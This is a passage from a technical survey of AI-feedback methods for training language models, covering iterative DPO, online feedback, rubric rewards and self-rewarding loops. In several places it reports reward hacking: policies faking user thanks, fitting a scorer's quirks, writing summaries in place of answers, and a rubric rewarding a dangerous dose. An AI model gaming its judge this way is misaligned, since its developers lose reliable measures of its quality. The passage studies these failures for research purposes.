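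They then split a fixed total number of pairs into different numbers of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave better and more stable results, but the benefit became marginal once rounds shrank below a certain size, and they settled on 20,000 pairs a round. This is fairly direct support for resampling, though some of the effect may come from the reference model, which also changed more often.

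Tsai and colleagues' results leave more doubt. When they removed GPT-4o's own answers from the candidates, Llama's win rate after three rounds was 37.0%, the same as with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. The two runs differed in their data and amount of training, so the comparison isn't clean. They say a proper test would train only on the first round's pairs, with the same number of updates, but they did not run it.

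Pairs from earlier rounds remain useful in iterative DPO as well. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, leaving them out lowered the length-controlled win rate from 44.9% to 35.0%, possibly because the policy returned to behaviour that those rounds had penalised.

A test by Rosset and colleagues seems to contradict the advice to pool the data and restart. They pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them, and trained once from the initial model. This model had a lower length-controlled win rate than the one trained round by round (18.6% against 22.6%), but a higher score on another benchmark, MT-Bench (7.70 against 7.48).

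The two results are compatible because the studies used the pooled data differently. Wolf and colleagues used it to fit a reward model, which then scored fresh responses from the policy. Rosset and colleagues' restarted model learned directly from pairs that later policies had written, so most of its data was off-policy. It also had only one round's worth of movement away from the reference, while the original model had three.

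### What the labels cost

Each new round needs new labels. In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) put the cost of GPT-4's labels for Direct Nash Optimization at $34,000 and propose using the policy's own probabilities as a cheaper judge. Tsai and colleagues counted about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o in a three-round run. About half were to write GPT-4o's own answers, and the other half each rated all six responses to a prompt.

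More rounds don't necessarily require more labels. Tsai and colleagues split about 64,000 prompts into three parts and used one part per round, so the judge rated each prompt's responses once, as it would have in a single round. The extra rounds mainly add organisational work, because training has to stop while the policy generates responses and the judge rates them. On four A100 GPUs, each round took three to four hours of generation, about two of rating and six to eight of training.

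### How many rounds are worthwhile

Two or three rounds bring most of the benefit in many experiments, but the number depends on what developers measure. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' model gained another eight points on AlpacaEval in its third round. On Arena-Hard, one round of DPO raised its score from 13.0 to 22.1, while three rounds with the length penalty brought it to only 20.7. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.0% at the start to 65.8% after the third round. In Rosset and colleagues' six-round run, AlpacaEval scores improved through the last round, but MT-Bench scores peaked in the second.

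Gains may stop sooner with a weaker judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, both of Tsai and colleagues' models improved against GPT-4o in all three rounds. With Llama 3.1 70B, the third round added almost nothing, and with Mistral Large, the first round was the best. Each result comes from a single run, and Mistral Large also formatted its ratings less consistently, so the quality of its judgments may not be the cause.

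Label noise has a clearer effect. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) randomly reversed 10% of the labels in each of three rounds. Standard iterative DPO peaked in the second round and got worse in the third. They attribute this to errors from each round entering the next round's reference and accumulating there. To reduce this, they built each new reference by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights learned from the preference data. A fixed reference would avoid the accumulation but keep the policy close to the SFT model.

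Other applications show a similar pattern. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to put another model's internal activations into words, ran up to six rounds of DPO and found large gains in the first few and smaller ones afterwards. *BideDPO* (2025), a method for image generation, improved until the third round and got slightly worse in the fourth, which the paper attributes to the generator beginning to fit the quirks of the automatic scorer.

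Later pairs also contain less information. Shen and colleagues found that a policy's own responses to a prompt are much more alike than responses from different models, which makes them harder to rank. *BideDPO* suggests that the difference between preferred and rejected samples becomes subtler as the generator improves.

Developers can't know the right number of rounds in advance, so they usually save the policy after each round and keep the version that does best on validation data. Direct Nash Optimization and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* select their final model this way. Validation needs a different judge or human raters, because a policy that has learned to exploit the training judge will keep scoring well with it.

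## Feedback at every training step

When each round is a single training step, the policy writes a few answers, a judge compares or scores them, and the parameters change once before the policy writes more. The judge therefore always evaluates answers from the current policy. This method doesn't need a reward model, which could become outdated as the policy changes, but the judge has to run throughout training.

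### Online AI feedback

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this to DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step, they sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy, have the judge pick the better one, and take one gradient step on the DPO loss for that pair. They give the judge each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did for labeling. The reference model is the SFT model throughout, so preferences don't accumulate across steps as they do in iterative DPO with a moving reference.

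There is one mathematical subtlety. In ordinary DPO the parameters $\theta$ appear only in the loss $\ell$. Here they also determine which responses the policy samples, so the full gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\;\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\big].$$

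Guo and colleagues keep the first term and drop the second, so no gradient passes through the sampling or the judging. The second term would help little, because it lowers the loss by making the policy generate pairs of answers that it already ranks as the judge does, whether or not the answers are good.

The experiments used Lee and colleagues' three tasks, with PaLM 2 XS as the policy and PaLM 2 L as the judge. The baseline was offline DPO, trained on fixed pairs that people had labeled. Three human raters scored each response from 1 to 5.

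| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Mean score, online | Mean score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The advantage extends to losses other than DPO's. On summaries, the online version beat the offline version in 64.81% of comparisons with IPO, whose loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, and in 71.43% with SLiC, whose loss is zero once the gap is wide enough. With longer training, offline DPO's win rate against SFT, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, fell sharply at around step 3,500, while the online policy kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps.

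In these comparisons, the offline policy learned from human labels on old responses, while the online policy learned from AI labels on new ones, so the effects of the label source and the age of the responses can't be separated. A third policy, trained with offline DPO on PaLM 2 L's labels for the old pairs, would have separated them, but the published comparisons don't include one. Shen and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, suggests that using new responses produced much of the gain, since changing the source of the responses made a difference there and changing the judge made hardly any.

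In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and called the rest ties. RLAIF and online DPO used the same judge, so judge quality can't explain the difference between them. Online DPO produced considerably longer summaries, which raters tend to favour, but it also scored higher than the other methods among summaries of similar length.

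To find the source of the advantage over RLAIF, Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with RLAIF's reward model in place of the judge. This policy beat RLAIF, so the training algorithm accounts for some of the gain. But it won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained with the judge, again according to Gemini Pro. They attribute that loss to the reward model becoming outdated as the policy changed. However, they followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure, in which the reward model is far smaller than the judge, so accuracy lost in distillation may also have contributed.

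### Weaker judges

The results depend heavily on the judge. Guo and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges and used Gemini Pro to compare the resulting policies with the earlier ones. The table gives online DPO's win rates.

| Judge for online DPO | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
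| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

With the smallest judge, online DPO lost to offline DPO trained on human labels, and with the middle one it nearly tied. Fresh responses therefore make up for only some of a judge's weakness. Human raters gave similar results, scoring the policy trained with PaLM 2 XS at 3.41, RLHF at 3.38 and offline DPO at 3.46. Still, matching RLHF with a judge no larger than the policy is a respectable result, given how often this judge's labels had differed from people's in Lee and colleagues' tests.

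A judge can improve a policy larger than itself. On helpfulness, PaLM 2 S trained with PaLM 2 XS as its judge beat the SFT model 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time. With PaLM 2 L as judge, the figures were 92% and 89%. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can help because choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one. Sharma and colleagues' doubts about whether this holds for language models remain relevant despite this result.

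Developers can change what the policy learns by editing the judge's prompt, much as they can by editing Constitutional AI's principles. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer short helpful answers, average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and a prompt for very short ones reduced it to 40. The human quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.72 with the first prompt and 3.26 with the second, still above the SFT model's 3.19. One-round RLAIF would have needed new labels and a new reward model for each change.

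In early runs, the policy learned to continue the conversation on the user's behalf and have the user thank it for being very helpful. The judge evidently favored such responses, so the researchers added a note to its prompt saying that they don't count as helpful.

### Direct RLAIF

Direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF) also consults the judge at every step, but asks for a score instead of a comparison. Lee and colleagues introduced it as a quicker alternative to iterative RLAIF, which they considered too time-consuming. The prompt describes the judge as an expert rater and asks for a score from 1, "awful", to 10, a perfect summary. As with preference labels, they read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of letting the judge write one. After rescaling the ten probabilities to add up to one, they compute

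$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y),\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{2\,s(x,y)-11}{9}.$$

The second formula rescales scores linearly, from a reward of −1 for a score of 1 to a reward of 1 for a score of 10.

Suppose the judge gives "6" a probability of 0.08, "7" 0.24, "8" 0.40 and "9" 0.08, and the other 0.20 goes to tokens that aren't scores. Rescaling gives 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10. The score is

$$6(0.10)+7(0.30)+8(0.50)+9(0.10)=7.6,$$

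and the reward is 0.47. If another summary of the same post gets 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, its score is 7.4 and its reward 0.42. The most probable score is 8 in both cases, so a judge that simply wrote down a number would probably have rated them equally. The small difference matters in training. With the reward and KL weights of Lee and colleagues' other runs, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the first summary over the second by about 2.3.

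The researchers used PaLM 2 XS as the judge to save compute. Human evaluators preferred d-RLAIF's summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time. They preferred those of an ordinary RLAIF policy with the same small judge to the SFT model's 68% of the time, and chose d-RLAIF over that policy in 60% of direct comparisons. After correcting for length, d-RLAIF's win rate fell to 65% against SFT and 56% against ordinary RLAIF. On helpfulness, where the judge and the initial policy were the same checkpoint, d-RLAIF beat SFT 66% of the time.

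Lee and colleagues give two possible reasons for the improvement over ordinary RLAIF: the policy learns directly from the judge, and there is no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. Their experiment doesn't rule out a third. PaLM 2 XS, the judge, has a strong position bias when it compares two summaries, which can't arise when it scores one at a time. Some of the gain may therefore come from scoring being an easier task for this particular judge.

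### Groups of responses

Much of the later work puts the judge inside GRPO, the group-based algorithm that also trained some of the reasoning judges. For each prompt, the policy writes $G$ responses, the judge gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each response gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The advantage sets the direction and size of the update. The group's average is the baseline, so no second model is needed to estimate it.

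When the rewards come from a judge, dividing by the standard deviation can give a tiny preference, or a random fluctuation in the judge's scores, as much effect on the policy as a large difference in quality. If four responses score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the best one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantages are the same if the scores are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. If all the scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

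A judge in GRPO therefore has to distinguish reliably among answers that are often about equally good. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explicitly requires the scoring criteria to separate the candidates even when all of them are broadly acceptable.

### Rubrics and checklists

A score from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what matters. Many developers now give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, present this as an extension of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on a piece of code. Their reward for a response is

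$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric with one criterion that a program can check gives back the verifiable reward.

One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The table shows a condensed version of the rubric, with the weights they used in training. The last column marks the criteria met by an answer that gives the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommends the full 780.

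| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the base deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

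The answer earns 1.7 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.32, or 0.45 if the judge overlooks the second half of the calculation criterion. A wrong and dangerous recommendation therefore still receives about a third of the full reward or more. In GRPO this is harmless if another response in the group gives the right dose, but if none does, training reinforces the best-presented wrong answer.

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best variant, the judge saw the rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula above. The baseline was a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, which is close to direct RLAIF. Compared with this baseline, the best variant raised results by up to 31% in relative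 terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physicians' grading criteria, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

A smaller experiment on HealthBench shows what the rubric itself contributes:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
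| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a good answer brought nearly two-thirds of the total improvement over the plain score. A rubric written without a good answer did about as well, and combining the two worked best. Weighting the criteria seems to matter little, since leaving out the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8% in another test. A fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts worked poorly because it missed what each question required.

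GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in these experiments and also graded the HealthBench answers, so the scores would overstate a policy's quality if it had overfitted to that model's grading. The physicians' criteria limit the problem, and the multiple-choice results, which hardly depend on a judge, confirm some real improvement. *Rubricon* (2026) has the same weakness. Its refined rubrics produced better policies than an earlier method at every checkpoint, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored the responses both in training and in the final evaluation.

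The clearest evidence that splitting up the judgment helps comes from a study with only one round of labels. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) ran offline DPO on pairs that Qwen2.5-72B labeled either with or without a checklist of yes/no questions written for each instruction. The checklist version also used small programs to check things like required keywords. On FollowBench, which measures how often an answer satisfies all the constraints in an instruction, the policy scored 71.4% before training, 70.3% after training on labels made without checklists, and 75.3% after training on labels made with them. The checklist policy was the only one to improve on all five benchmarks, though a good conventional reward model did better on AlpacaEval.

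One of its examples suggests why. When rating translations of a greeting into Spanish, the plain judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled string of several languages. With a checklist, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0. The checking program passed both, so it couldn't have replaced the judge.

Later systems calculate the reward differently. For agents that write research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 4 and adds smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rubrics in which faults have negative weights and a response gets credit for each fault it avoids.

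### What laboratories report

Two Chinese laboratories have published accounts of how they use such feedback in large models. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K2, released in 2025, acts as its own critic on tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a research report, and judges its responses against rubrics. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a researcher's notes on the model, adds that the critic compares responses in pairs. Mathematics, code and logic puzzles have verifiable rewards instead. A language model also judges simulated sessions in which the policy uses tools, and only the good sessions become training data, so AI feedback there acts as a filter rather than a reward.

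*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar division. Programs and test cases provide the reward where possible. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which writes out its evaluations. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring very robust and requires only a small set of human annotations, but gives no figures to support the claim.

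DeepSeek uses GRPO to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combines more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big).$$

This is also feedback from a model on current answers, but it covers every token, whereas a judge gives one verdict on the whole response. It is closely related to the RLHF objective, which, as the first section showed, equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the reward. If a specialist had reached the exact solution for its reward, distilling from it would amount to training on that reward directly. Distillation would also transfer the specialist's mistakes, including any learned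 by exploiting a judge.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses only supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. It attributes essentially all of its gains to better data and environments, including automatically generated tasks with reference solutions and reward signals. This shifts some of the AI's work from judging answers to writing problems whose answers can be checked. As *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out, such rewards are available only where answers can be verified, so open-ended requests still need a judge.

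### Judge calls and cost

Judging at every step usually takes many more calls than judging in rounds. The table estimates them from the published settings.

| Training run | What the judge reads | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| One-round RLAIF on summaries (Lee and colleagues) | 92,000 pairs, in both orders | 184,000 |
| Three rounds of iterative DPO (Tsai and colleagues) | Six responses per prompt, rated together | 63,000 |
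| Online DPO, first 4,000 steps (Guo and colleagues) | 512,000 pairs, in both orders | 1,024,000 |
| Direct RLAIF, if trained as long as RLAIF (Lee and colleagues) | Each summary once | About 940,000 |
| GRPO, one pass over 20,000 prompts (Gunjal and colleagues) | 16 responses per prompt, one overall score each | 320,000 |
| The same, judging each criterion separately | 7.5 criteria per response | 2,400,000 |

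At the 2023 GPT-4 prices that Lee and colleagues used, processing the prompts would cost about $25,000 for the online DPO run and $4,600 for the one-round run. Cost is now often a minor concern. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model for 50 steps on instructions with about 7.4 criteria each, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, at a cost of about $12. With 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, that is about a tenth of a cent per response.

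The compute needed depends on how the judge scores responses. The judge in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* scores one criterion at a time as yes, part or no, while the judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scores every item in the rubric in one call. More careful judging can be slow. The checklist study averaged 25 scores for each item, which took 92 hours on eight H100 processors for one pair of responses per instruction. With 16 responses per instruction, as in Gunjal and colleagues' training, a single pass would take about a month. Using five scores instead of 25 cut the time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit.

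Training in rounds also lets the judge process a large batch at once, separately from the policy's updates. When feedback comes at every step, the policy has to wait for the judgments or train on slightly old ones. This favours small, fast judges such as PaLM 2 XS, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, which tend to be less accurate, but a rubric helps. When Gunjal and colleagues tried judges of different sizes, policies trained with rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for those trained with plain scores. The gain was largest with the weakest judge.

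### Exposure to the judge's errors

When the judge scores responses during training, its verdict is the reward. This removes the gap between the reward model and the judge, but the policy now trains directly on the judge's errors, with hundreds of thousands of attempts that could exploit them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking in this setting as overfitting to a brittle rubric. In early experiments for the checklist study, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response. To prevent this, every checklist gained a criterion that the answer must address the request directly.

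Training in rounds has the same weakness if the judge stays fixed, but developers can read the new responses and correct the judge's prompt between rounds. In continuous training, they have to look for problems during the run. Rubrics make this easier because the scores show which criterion a policy has started to satisfy suspiciously often. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* tries to prevent some exploits by telling the model that writes the rubrics to avoid criteria that a policy could meet with templates, keywords or length alone.

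In the *Autorubric* run, the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. A decline is easier to notice than a misleading score, and overoptimisation doesn't always lower the score, so developers also need an outside check. Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro and human raters. *Autorubric* used GPT-5.4-mini to grade new responses from the original and trained models. The result pointed in the same direction as the training judge's scores but was inconclusive, because both the responses and the judge had changed.

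## When the model judges its own answers

Most of the judges described so far were larger than the policy or had special training. The small judge that Lee and colleagues used for summaries, PaLM 2 XS, was the same size as the policy and had no special training. The policy trained on its labels beat the SFT model 68% of the time. With the much larger PaLM 2 L as the judge, the figure was 71%, which was not significantly better (p = 0.07). The small judge was a general instruction-tuned model and the policy started from a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, so this wasn't strictly a model judging itself. In the direct RLAIF run on helpfulness, the model did judge itself, because the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. The trained policy beat that checkpoint 66% of the time.

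That model received only prompts and a request to rate its own answers, with no outside feedback on them, yet people preferred its later answers to its earlier ones.

### Where the gain could come from

One explanation for why a model can improve by judging its own answers is that judging is easier than writing. A model may recognise that a summary is muddled even if it couldn't have written a clearer one. Another is that the judging prompt draws out knowledge that the model doesn't use in ordinary answers. For example, a request to rate a summary for accuracy and coverage names criteria that a plain request for a summary leaves out. A third is that the model already writes good answers some of the time, and training makes the answers it rates well more likely. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) reports a theory in which this is called "sharpening".

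These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If judging is easier than writing, gains should be largest on tasks where faults are easy to spot but hard to avoid. If the gains come from the criteria in the judging prompt, adding those criteria to the ordinary request should improve the original model's answers about as much as training does. If training only makes the model more likely to produce answers it already rates highly, sampling many answers from the original model and keeping the one it rates highest should match the trained policy. Lee and colleagues' win rates are consistent with all three explanations.

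Surprisingly, PaLM 2 XS was a good enough judge even though it agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs. Training magnifies slight preferences, as the section on one-round RLAIF showed, so a judge that is right somewhat more often than not can produce a policy that nearly always gives the better answer, provided the judge's mistakes don't follow a pattern. If the judge consistently prefers a worse kind of answer, training amplifies that preference just as strongly.

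### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a complete training loop on self-judgment. It is iterative DPO with the latest policy as the judge. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. Each round then had these steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples.
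2. The latest policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores each answer out of 5, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It writes a short justification before the score. It does this three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the next policy, which does both the writing and the judging in the next round.

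The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. In the results table, AlpacaEval is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, without length control, and judging accuracy is the share of held-out answer pairs that the model ranked the same way people did.

| Measure | Seed model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
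| Judging accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long, and GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for part of the gain. When they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, the later policies had a larger advantage over an SFT baseline. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and GSM8K scores fell. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge, which fits the sharpening account.

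The loop relied on outside help, despite its name. To make the judging examples, Yuan and colleagues had an SFT model score answers that people had ranked, and kept only the evaluations that agreed with the human order. Those examples raised judging accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, while two rounds of self-training added another 3.0 points. That last gain is uncertain because the test set contained only 541 answers to about 190 prompts. Claude 2, an outside model, also helped decide when to stop each round of training.

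Yuan and colleagues also tried another judging prompt with a five-point scale, which described each score as a separate quality level instead of adding up points. With the same SFT model as judge, accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 65.1% for the additive prompt. Prompt wording mattered much more here than in Lee and colleagues' tests, where it changed agreement by two or three percentage points at most. The difference supports the idea that a judging prompt can draw out knowledge, though a figure so far below 50% suggests that many pairs received tied scores.

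In the other experiment, they trained only on good self-generated answers, and this didn't help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later got a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Fine-tuning on the answers the model had rated highest raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 6.0% to at most 7.3%, while DPO on self-judged pairs raised it to 19.7%. Copying the best-rated of several samples is the simplest form of sharpening, and it achieved little. DPO can go further because it keeps pushing the model in the direction in which chosen answers differ from rejected ones, even past the best sample.

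### A frozen judge and a changing one

Lee and colleagues kept the judge fixed while the policy changed in their helpfulness experiment, but in Yuan and colleagues' loop the policy was also the judge, so the judge changed every round. Yuan and colleagues hoped that better judging would lead to better answers and vice versa, but they didn't run the same loop with a frozen judge for comparison.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable a model's verdicts on its own answers have to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions for three rounds and measured how often its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's, which they treated as correct. Without intervention, agreement started at 84.8%, and the share of answers GPT-5 approved rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. They then corrected some of the model's wrong verdicts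 or reversed some of its right ones. With corrections, approval reached 95.6%. When reversals lowered initial agreement to about 81%, approval barely rose, and when they lowered it to 72.1%, approval fell by 13.3 points.

Most of that loss came from letting the judge change with the policy. After a first update shared by both versions of the loop, approval fell another 12.8 points by the third round when the judge changed and 0.1 points when it was frozen.

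A short calculation shows why the judge can move in either direction. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss that trains the answers, $L_J$ a loss that measures errors in judging, and $g_J$ its gradient. An update with a small step size $\eta$ changes the judging loss to approximately

$$L_J(\theta-\eta\,g_A)\approx L_J(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_A,g_J\rangle .$$

Training the model to answer better also improves its judging if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, as seems to have happened with Yuan and colleagues' model. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the training makes the judge worse, which also worsens the next round's labels. Zhu and colleagues measured mostly positive alignment for training that improved answer quality, but negative alignment when they concentrated training on prompts where the model's verdicts on its own answers were least reliable.

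The loop can also fail without interference. Llama 3.2 3B began with 71.8% agreement, and over three ordinary rounds its share of approved answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. When Zhu and colleagues weakened the parts of each update that would change the model's verdicts, the share fell only to 84.4%.

The agreement figures are not a universal threshold, because Zhu and colleagues say the critical range depends on the model and task. Agreement is also a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a judge's feedback. If GPT-5 approves 89.9% of the answers, a judge that approves everything agrees with it 89.9% of the time, more often than Llama 3.1 8B did, but produces no preference pairs. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a related, more general problem. They treat self-improvement as making a model's behaviour consistent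 with its own evaluations of that behaviour, and warn that consistency alone has trivial solutions. They recommend combining it with an objective based on outside data or rewards.

### Training the judging as well

Ordinary self-rewarding trains the model only on answers, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains it on judgments. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one eleven times. It then takes the answer whose scores vary most and compares the judgments of that answer in pairs, picking the one that better applies the scoring rules. The best and worst judgments become a DPO pair for the judging task, alongside the usual pair of answers.

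The method also controls answer length. It chooses the shortest of the answers scored close to the top and rejects the longest of those scored close to the bottom. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters for all four rounds. A first stage of fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples brought Llama 3 8B Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 25.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives its length-controlled win rates after that stage.

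| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

The first row may be the more important one. It shows a ten-point gain from self-judged answers with hardly any growth in length, so length can't fully explain why self-rewarding works.

The evidence for training the judge is weaker. The experiment used pairs of judgments only in the first two rounds, and after the third round the two methods were less than a point apart. Most of the final four-point difference appeared in the fourth round, when both methods were training only on answers. Better judging may take time to improve the answers, or the difference may be partly due to chance. Training the judge also still requires a trustworthy judge, because the same model compares the judgments and is biased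 towards longer ones, a bias the experiment had to filter out.

### Reading the reward from the policy

A model trained with DPO can rate answers without a judging prompt. The first section showed that the reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $g(x,y)$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Ranking those answers therefore only requires comparing how much more probable each has become since DPO began.

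Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used this to label new pairs, a method they call DICE. They took two models that others had trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, so they subtracted a penalty for each character and set its size to bring the average length difference close to zero. They also mixed in old UltraFeedback pairs. The table compares DICE with asking the same model for scores, again in length-controlled win rates.

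| Policy | Source of the reward | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompted score | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | Prompted score | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that whole-number scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good. A log-ratio rarely produces ties. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, the log-ratio agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preferences.

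But most of the gain came from the length penalty. Without the penalty or the old pairs, Zephyr's first round reached only 13.3, lower than with prompted scores. Adding only the penalty raised this to 18.9. The table therefore doesn't show that the log-ratio is a better judge than a prompt.

The mathematics suggests the same. Call the model before DPO $\pi_{-1}$ and the model after it $\pi_0$. If the next round reached the exact solution for the unpenalised log-ratio reward, the result would be

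$$\pi_1\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\!\Big(\log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{-1}}\Big)=\frac{\pi_0^2}{\pi_{-1}}.$$

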